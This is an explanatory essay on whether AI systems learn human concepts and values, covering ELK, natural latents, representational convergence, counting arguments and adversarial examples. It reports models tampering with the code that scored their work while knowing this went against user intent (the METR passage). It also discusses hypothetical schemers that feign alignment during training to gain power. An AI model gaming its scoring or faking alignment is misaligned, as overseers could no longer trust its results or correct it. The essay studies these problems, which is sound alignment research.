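Yudkowsky's two batches of smile examples have the same structure. The first two situations match his eleven labelled items, which both rules fit, and the third matches the molecular smiley. The vault is harder in one respect, because nobody watching the video can label an undetectable theft. If people mislabel even one training case, the human simulator will copy the mistake and score better than the direct translator.

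Christiano and colleagues tested each possible remedy by looking for a plausible case in which it would fail. One remedy penalises complicated reporters. This seems to favour the direct translator, which needs only a kind of dictionary, over the human simulator, which has to contain a whole human picture of the world. But the dictionary may grow as the predictor becomes larger and its concepts less familiar, while the human picture stays the same size. Once the dictionary became the more complicated of the two, the penalty would favour the simulator.

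Another strategy, which received an honourable mention in the Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results*, compares two worlds with identical camera images, one with the diamond safe and one with it stolen. The human simulator has to give the same answers in both, so the strategy rewards reporters whose answers depend on what is really happening. But those answers can differ between the two worlds without being true.

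Experiments with existing models have gone better than this worst-case analysis might suggest. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) studied language models in games with hidden information. The researchers trained probes, simple classifiers that read a network's internal activity, to recover the hidden facts. The probes did better than the models' stated answers in four of five cases. The researchers also trained the same kind of classifier on the raw information in the prompt, and concluded from the comparison that the probes were reading inferences the model had already made. *Split Personality Training* (2026) reports that earlier work by Mallen and Belrose on "quirky" models found that probes could recover correct answers even when the models' outputs were wrong.

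Asking the model may sometimes work nearly as well. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) compared a model's answer when asked once for a probability with a belief inferred from many of its responses. For the best models, the single answer had over 90% of the inferred belief's predictive performance, but it was a much poorer guide for weak models. However, this compares outputs with other outputs, and a human simulator could be just as consistent.

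The experimenters knew the hidden facts in the games, so they could check the probes against them. These experiments therefore show that models can contain information they do not output, but not how to choose between the two reporters when people cannot check the answer.

### When two learners must share a concept

The search would be easier if the machine's model already had a part for each human concept. The AI safety researcher John Wentworth has developed the natural abstraction hypothesis, according to which many different learners, including humans, converge on the same high-level concepts. Legg relied on a similar idea in 2008 when he replied to Yudkowsky that intelligence requires deep and reliable abstractions.

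Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, proved when such a match is guaranteed. They consider two agents, Alice and Bob, who make the same predictions about two parts of the world, X₁ and X₂. Each agent explains the connection between the parts with a latent, an unobserved variable such as temperature. Alice's latent Λ is "natural" if it meets two conditions:

- Mediation: once Λ is known, X₁ gives no further information about X₂. In symbols, P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) P(X₂ | Λ).
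- Redundancy: X₁ alone is enough to work out Λ, and so is X₂ alone.

The temperature of a gas in a closed container comes close to meeting both conditions. Either of two small regions, far apart, is enough to estimate the temperature. Given the temperature, the detailed motions in one region provide almost no information about those in the other.

According to the theorem, Alice can be sure that her latent is a function of whatever latent Bob uses to explain the connection if and only if hers is natural. Bob's latent must carry all the information that the two parts share. If Alice can work out her latent from either part alone, it belongs to that shared information, so Bob's latent determines it. Conversely, Bob could use either X₁ or X₂ as his latent. Alice's latent is a function of his in both cases only if each part alone determines it, which is the redundancy condition.

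The result also holds approximately. Wentworth and Lorell imagine flipping a coin of unknown bias in two batches of 1,000 and noting the winner of each batch, the side that came up more often. The same side almost always wins both, so someone who knows the second winner has an average uncertainty of 0.058 bits about the first, compared with 1 bit for a fair coin flip. The coin's bias therefore determines the winner to within about 0.12 bits.

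Wentworth and Lorell point out that some situations have no natural latent, even approximately. They also give only informal reasons to expect real learners to use natural latents where they exist, such as the need to pass on information in compact form. The theorem guarantees that a translation exists but doesn't give a way to find it. In the vault example, it might show that a direct translator is possible, but training could still produce the human simulator.

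### How similar learned concepts are

Du, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Human-like object concept representations emerge naturally in multimodal large language models*, used an odd-one-out test to compare machine and human concepts. They gave GPT-3.5 descriptions of three objects, or showed Gemini Pro Vision three pictures, and asked which object was least like the others. They collected 4.7 million judgments from each model, covering 1,854 objects, and compared them with existing human judgments. For people and for each model, 66 dimensions accounted for most of the predictable pattern in the choices. People and both models shared 38 of these, including dimensions related to animals and food, although the threshold for a match was a lenient correlation of 0.2. People also used dimensions such as "red", "black" and "spherical" that neither model had.

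Both models are now old, and both learned from enormous amounts of human writing. They may have picked up human categories from that text, so their agreement with people is weak evidence that a learner trained without it would arrive at the same concepts.

*Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels* (Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues, 2024) tested vision models that learn mainly from images on picking the odd one out of three pictures. When two pictures belonged to one category and the third to another, many models matched the majority human choice about as often as people agreed with one another, or more often. They did much worse when all three came from broadly different categories, matching the majority choice in 36–57% of cases, where guessing would give 33% and people agreed with one another 62% of the time. *Teaching AI to see the world more like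 we do* (Lampinen and Greff, 2025) gives the example of a fox, a starfish and a cat. Most people pick the starfish, but most vision models pick the cat, because they rely more on features such as background colour and texture.

Muttenthaler and colleagues then trained the models on millions of artificial judgments, generated by another model that they had fitted to human choices. The models' agreement with people on the broad comparisons rose to 66–69%. The models also became more like one another, so at least some of that convergence had to come from the human choices.

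Researchers have also compared models with one another. In 2024, Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which holds that networks converge on a shared representation of reality as they become more capable, even if some learn from images and others from text. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, showed that some popular similarity scores rise with network size even when the networks' representations are unrelated. They corrected for this by shuffling the pairs of examples and measuring the similarity that remained by chance. After the correction, the convergence in overall structure largely disappeared, but different networks still tended to place the same examples near each other.

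*Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) questions how much even that agreement means. An image model and a text model shared 13.5% of each item's ten nearest neighbours in a collection of 1,024 image-caption pairs, but 0.8% in a collection of 15 million. In a small collection, both models may match a car with another car because nothing closer is available. In a large one, the image model can find a car in the same pose while the text model finds a caption about the same make. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) attributes the drop at least partly to the measure, since ten neighbours cover a much smaller distance in a larger collection. Koepke and colleagues also found stable agreement when they let the number of neighbours grow with the collection. Under either account, models could share broad categories such as "car" but arrange the contents of each category differently.

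Some of the similarity may come from the models' shared design rather than from learning about the world. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) reports that untrained language models scored 0.864 on a standard similarity measure, while trained ones scored 0.612. Gröger and colleagues found that network size inflates this measure, so the exact figures should be read with caution.

### From "tree" to "happiness"

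Almost all of this evidence concerns objects, but some work on words includes emotion. Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, compared how people and language models represent about 4,442 words. The models resembled people on features unrelated to the senses or movement, but less so on sensory and motor features. An earlier version, *Does Conceptual Representation Require Embodiment?* (2023), included emotion in the comparison and found strong agreement outside the sensory and motor areas. A language model may therefore have less trouble with "happiness" than with "red". But agreement about what a word usually suggests doesn't show that models and people would agree on whether it applies in a new kind of case.

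Wentworth and Lorell's conditions help to separate happiness as a mood from happiness worth wanting. A person's mood is plausibly a natural latent, because face and voice each reveal it and it largely explains why they vary together. Convergence would therefore support Hibbard's confidence that machines could learn to recognise it. But contentment produced by a drug in the water supply would fit the same concept. Whether anyone should want that contentment depends on other things people value, and faces and voices carry little information about those.

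A machine that predicts people well might also represent what they value, since their values affect what they do and say. The same ambiguity as in the vault example would then arise, because what people would approve of if they understood a situation can differ from what they approve of when they see it on camera.

*Implications of automated ontology identification* raises a further puzzle. Suppose a method could learn the right translation from human answers to purely objective questions, even though the right translation depends on human values. The answers did not contain the information about values, so it must have come from somewhere else. One reply in the discussion is that it came from assuming there is a true boundary for the method to find. That assumption is reasonable for a diamond in a vault but much harder to defend for a case like Terri Schiavo's.

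## Language models that classify the molecular smiley correctly

Sixteen years after Yudkowsky posted *Magical Categories*, a reader commented that one of its examples had aged badly. Yudkowsky had given, as an example of wishful thinking, the idea of making a chess player by training a neural network on winning and losing sequences of moves. By the time of the comment, people had done roughly that, and the leading program, Stockfish, used a network trained on board positions. The reader thought the essay's argument still held. Alex Turner, an AI researcher, disagreed. He bet that a language model would classify the molecular smiley correctly, asked one, and reported that it did. He concluded that the simple words Yudkowsky mocked do work, and that counting possible concepts had been a mistake or at least irrelevant.

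The essay had been online since 2008, so a model's web training data may well have included both the example and the intended answer, which weakens the test. Another commenter objected that developers train such models to give answers that people rate highly, so a system that aimed only for high ratings would also say that molecular smileys are not what anyone wants. A third pointed out that a model can't predict which answer people will prefer unless it has already learned what they count as a smile. On that view, Turner's result is evidence against the claim that a learner will misplace the boundary of "smile", but hardly evidence about what a system would pursue.

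Turner also rejects the idea of a model that seeks ratings. In his view, training uses reward as a signal to adjust a network, which doesn't guarantee that the network will pursue reward as a goal.

Stuart Armstrong argues in *Value generalisation Theory of Change* (2026) that alignment depends on extending human values to new situations. He tested Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on a less familiar case, adapted from the story in which Plato defines man as a featherless biped and Diogenes holds up a plucked chicken. In Armstrong's version, a scientist defines humans by their upright stature and lack of natural clothing. A listener grabs "one of his fellows" by the neck and says that this one is not human because it is small, pale and a bit stupid. Claude defended the fellow's humanity. It recognised the Diogenes story and advised the listener to find a plucked bird instead, but it did not consider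 that he might already be holding one.

Armstrong admits that the prompt was misleading, since "fellow" usually means a person. A commenter added that an onlooker would have seen the chicken, while Claude had only a few words to go on. One trick question proves little, but it does show that Turner's test didn't check whether a model can recognize for itself when the usual description no longer fits. A machine acting in the world would have to do this, but Turner described the object and then asked for a judgment.

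### How much the count proves

Turner's complaint about counting follows an argument that Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope made in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (2024). They disputed the claim that training will probably produce a schemer, an AI that behaves well during training to gain power later. The case for that claim is that many different goals would lead an AI to scheme and few would make it honest. Belrose and Pope replied that, by the same reasoning, neural networks couldn't learn arithmetic.

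Their example is a network that learns to add four-digit numbers. There are 10,000² = 100 million pairs of numbers and 19,999 possible sums, so there are 19,999^100,000,000 ways to assign a sum to every pair. Training on 992 problems still leaves 19,999^(100,000,000 − 992) assignments that fit those problems perfectly. The share of these that get even half of the other problems right is too small for standard software to calculate. Yet trained networks generalise to problems they have not seen.

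Networks can represent rules that fit the training examples but fail on new ones, though training rarely finds them. In work that Belrose and Pope describe, Tom Goldstein and colleagues rewarded networks for failing on held-back examples. Some of the resulting networks were nearly perfect on the training examples and no better than chance on the held-back ones. Ordinary training found a network that got 98.5% of the held-back examples right, although there were bad networks close to it.

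This is strong evidence against treating all the rules that fit as equally likely. It is weaker evidence against the 2008 essay, where Yudkowsky said that the outcome depends on how the AI performs induction. The held-back sums also came from the same source as the training sums, whereas the tank story was about photographs from a different source. Belrose and Pope cite work by John Miller and colleagues in which training performance predicted test performance well even on fairly different data. CoinRun also gives them some support, because moving the coin in 2% of levels greatly improved the agent's behaviour even though countless strange rules would still have fitted.

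Defenders of counting say they never meant that every rule is equally likely. They would give more weight to rules that a network is likely to learn, and they expect most of that weight to fall on unwanted goals. But it is hard to say why the same weighting doesn't rule out things that already work, such as language models following instructions in languages that their instruction training barely covered. Turner thinks it would be more relevant to count network settings than rules, because some evidence suggests that training tends to find rules that many settings produce. But nobody knows how to make that count for a future system.

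*Counting arguments in AI safety*, a LessWrong post, explains the trouble with Bertrand's paradox, which is that "random" has no definite meaning until someone says how the choice is made. Suppose you draw a random line across a circle that has an equilateral triangle inscribed in it. The probability that the line is longer than a side of the triangle is 1/3 if you choose its two endpoints at random, 1/2 if you choose a random point along a radius and draw the line through it at right angles to the radius, and 1/4 if you choose the line's midpoint at random within the circle.

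The post's author accepts that counting provides some evidence, but less the further the count is from how developers train systems. In the comments, he supposed that very few of the possible DNA sequences for an animal as clever as a mouse would give it legs, yet evolution produces legs again and again. His view of counting seems about right for Yudkowsky's count too.

### Typical faces and highest-scoring faces

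In "Value is Fragile", Yudkowsky warned that leaving out one thing people value, such as their dislike of boredom, could produce a future that repeats a single perfect moment forever. Katja Grace replied in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022) that faces are fragile in the same sense, since a face without a nose looks badly wrong, yet programs that generate faces from examples almost never leave out the nose. A child drawing from memory might forget it, just as a person listing human values from memory might forget boredom. Grace thought a system that learned values from plenty of data might get them slightly wrong without leaving out anything so large.

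She allowed for one serious exception, a system that understands its situation and only pretends to have the goal its trainers want. Such a system's real goal could be almost anything, no matter how good the data is.

Nate Soares, Yudkowsky's colleague at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), answered on Twitter that he would take notice when the most face-like image possible looked human. He was distinguishing a generator from a detector. A generator produces faces like those in its training data, while a detector gives any image a score, and a search for the highest score may find something that no one would call a face. Yudkowsky's AI uses its concept of a smile as a score to maximise.

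Critics objected that people don't use image generators like that, and that the image at the centre of a generator's range is a normal face. An AI could similarly produce plans like those people make and use a score only to choose among them. This would keep it from making molecular smileys. It might also keep it from doing anything very new, so a developer who wanted a cure for ageing or a new kind of power station would have a reason to loosen the restriction.

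Adversarial examples show what can happen when a search looks for inputs that fool a detector. A program trains an image classifier by calculating how to adjust the network to reduce its error. An attacker can use the same calculation to increase the error by adjusting the image instead. Changes to many pixels, each too small for people to see, can make a network classify a bird as a bicycle with high confidence.

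*Ironing Out the Squiggles*, a 2024 essay by Zack Davis, describes an experiment by Andrew Ilyas and colleagues that helps explain why this happens. To simplify, they altered pictures of birds, in ways people can't see, until a network called them bicycles. They did the reverse with pictures of bicycles, then trained a new network on all the altered pictures with those wrong labels. The new network did well on unaltered pictures, so the invisible patterns must have been real signs of birds and bicycles, which the first network had used and people do not. As in the tank story, the first network had found a rule that worked on its data but was not the one its trainers had in mind.

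A second experiment in Davis's essay shows that a network may pass a large test without learning the right boundary. Justin Gilmer and colleagues trained a network to tell apart points on two high-dimensional spheres, one of radius 1 and one of radius 1.3. It made no errors on 10 million random points, but its boundary was wrong in most directions, so a deliberate search could find points that it misclassified.

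Robust training brings the attacker into the training process. Ordinary training looks for network settings θ that give a low average error L on images x with labels y. Aleksander Madry and colleagues instead looked for settings that do well against the worst small change δ to each image:

min over θ of the average of [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here ε limits the size of the change. With a network trained this way on handwritten digits, the attacker had to make changes that people could see, such as deleting part of the loop of a 9 to turn it into a 4. Guy Gaziv and colleagues attacked robustly trained networks by changing photographs by up to 30 units. Two ordinary photographs typically differ by about 130. The changes also affected what people reported seeing when they looked at the altered photographs for up to 0.8 seconds. Random changes of the same size had no such effect.

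In 2018, Yudkowsky predicted that powerful searches would still find "weird squiggles" in learned concepts by the time anyone tried to build human-level AI with these methods. Paul Christiano thought that larger networks, more data and adversarial training would probably remove them. Davis thinks the results with people are evidence for Christiano's view, but he does not think the problem is solved. Madry's networks remained vulnerable to other kinds of attack.

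A larger gap separates these results from the molecular smiley. In robust training, the trainer assumes that a slightly altered image keeps its label, and so needs no new labels. But a molecular smiley isn't a slightly altered photograph of a person. As a commenter on Davis's essay observed, an AI searching through everything it could do to the universe is under no limit like ε, and somebody would have to supply correct labels for whatever it found.

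### What Yudkowsky had predicted

Matthew Barnett's *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (2023) is the best-known attempt to settle what language models mean for Yudkowsky's old arguments. It concerns value identification, which means obtaining a usable function that distinguishes good outcomes from bad ones. A machine's understanding of human values would not by itself provide such a function, because the machine could understand them perfectly and still lie about them or stay silent. Barnett did not accuse Yudkowsky of thinking that a superintelligence would fail to understand people.

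GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time, gave sensible answers to ethical questions and generally did what users meant, even when they worded their requests loosely. Barnett argued that developers would soon be able to ask a model how good an outcome was and get answers about as reliable as an ordinary person's. They would still have to make an AI pursue the outcomes rated as good. But he argued that MIRI's researchers had described both tasks as hard, and that the first now looked much easier.

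Barnett supported this with a 2017 talk by Soares about the scene in *Fantasia* where Mickey Mouse enchants a broom to fill a cauldron and the broom floods the room. Soares called the scene fairly realistic, and said the first difficulty was that Mickey's objective left out other things he cared about. Barnett also quoted Rob Bensinger of MIRI, who conceded that he and Yudkowsky had not expected AI to handle language so well so early.

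Yudkowsky answered that he had never, since 1996, thought it would be hard for a superintelligence to predict what people would approve of. He considered such prediction easy in theory and thought the difficulty lay in shaping what a machine prefers. In his account, the complexity of human values matters because all of it has to get into the machine's preferences, by methods that are unreliable even for something simple.

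Someone on Barnett's side suggested that this had become easier too, because a short piece of code could tell an AI to ask GPT what is good. Someone else replied that an equally short piece of code could tell it to dial a random phone number and ask whoever answered, which no one thinks would make a superintelligence safe. Others thought the comparison unfair, because a person on the phone is slow and lacks context, while a language model could be part of the AI's own thinking.

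*Magical Categories* supports each side in part. Yudkowsky wrote that "the real problem of Friendly AI is one of communication", and contrasted this with the novice's idea that the problem is to coerce a machine that has its own desires. By communication he meant conveying the boundary of a category such as "good", which he said no training data available in the AI's childhood could fully specify. This is close to what Barnett calls value identification, and it is hard to reconcile with the view that only shaping preferences was ever supposed to be difficult.

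The reference to childhood also explains how Yudkowsky could worry about the boundary while believing that a superintelligence would understand people. He expected the machine to acquire its goal while it was too weak to understand the intended one. Language models have departed from that order by acquiring a good grasp of everyday moral concepts from human writing while still far from superintelligent.

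The end of the essay favours Yudkowsky, because the AI there has a perfect concept of a smile and still produces a disaster. He plainly did not think that correct classification was enough. But that AI does exactly what its makers told it to do, and their mistake was choosing smiles as the goal. The example doesn't show that a machine given a better goal would fail to adopt it. Yudkowsky later emphasised how hard it is to give a machine any chosen goal, which goes beyond what he argued in 2008.

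In May 2024 Yudkowsky added a note to *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*, objecting that people were misrepresenting it. He said the story was about how much information human values contain, and therefore how much a superintelligence would have to be made to want. It was never about what an AI could not understand, and he pointed out that the Outcome Pump in the story is not an AI.

Yudkowsky and Soares developed the argument in their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Its online supplement explains why an AI might not pursue what its developers trained it to pursue: "Because there are many ways to perform well in training." They still use a form of the counting argument, but apply it to goals instead of images.

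Barnett, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu responded in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (2025). They summarised the book's thesis as saying that current training methods will produce AIs with alien preferences, and that these AIs will kill everyone as a side effect once they are powerful enough. They complained that the book relies on an analogy with evolution and offers no theory that data could refute.

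Pope had attacked that analogy earlier. Yudkowsky often points out that evolution shaped people to seek food that helped them survive, but they ended up wanting ice cream. Pope replied that evolution acts on genes, which set up a learning process, and each person then learns from scratch. People come to like ice cream because they eat it and find it rewarding. AI training, he argued, adjusts the learned behaviour directly, and developers can choose not to reward the equivalent of ice cream. The objection is fair, but it assumes that developers can recognise the behaviour they shouldn't reward. That can be difficult, since OpenAI's users gave a thumbs-up to flattering answers.

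### Knowing what people want and doing something else

Experiments on today's models have given mixed results on whether a model that knows what people mean will act on that knowledge. They cannot show what a superintelligence would want.

In June 2025 the evaluation group METR reported that recent models sometimes cheated on programming and research tasks, for example by tampering with the code that scored their work. When METR asked a model that had cheated whether its solution matched what the user intended, it said no. The model could apply the concept of the user's intent correctly, but the concept had not guided its work. This is a small, clear case of the gap Yudkowsky describes, although chasing scores is a much less alien goal than those he fears.

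In *Teaching Claude Why* (2026), Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic studied what kind of training closes the gap. They trained older Claude models to advise people facing ethical dilemmas. This reduced the models' own misbehaviour to about zero on a test that put them in fictional dilemmas, although giving advice is quite different from being in the situation. Training them on stories about AIs that behave well, and on documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow, also helped. Training directly on cases like those in the test worked less well, improving the test score but making no difference in separate audits.

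That last result is similar to what happened with the CoinRun agent. The difference between the two kinds of training suggests that reasons and examples from many settings can teach at least current models something broader than a list of correct actions.
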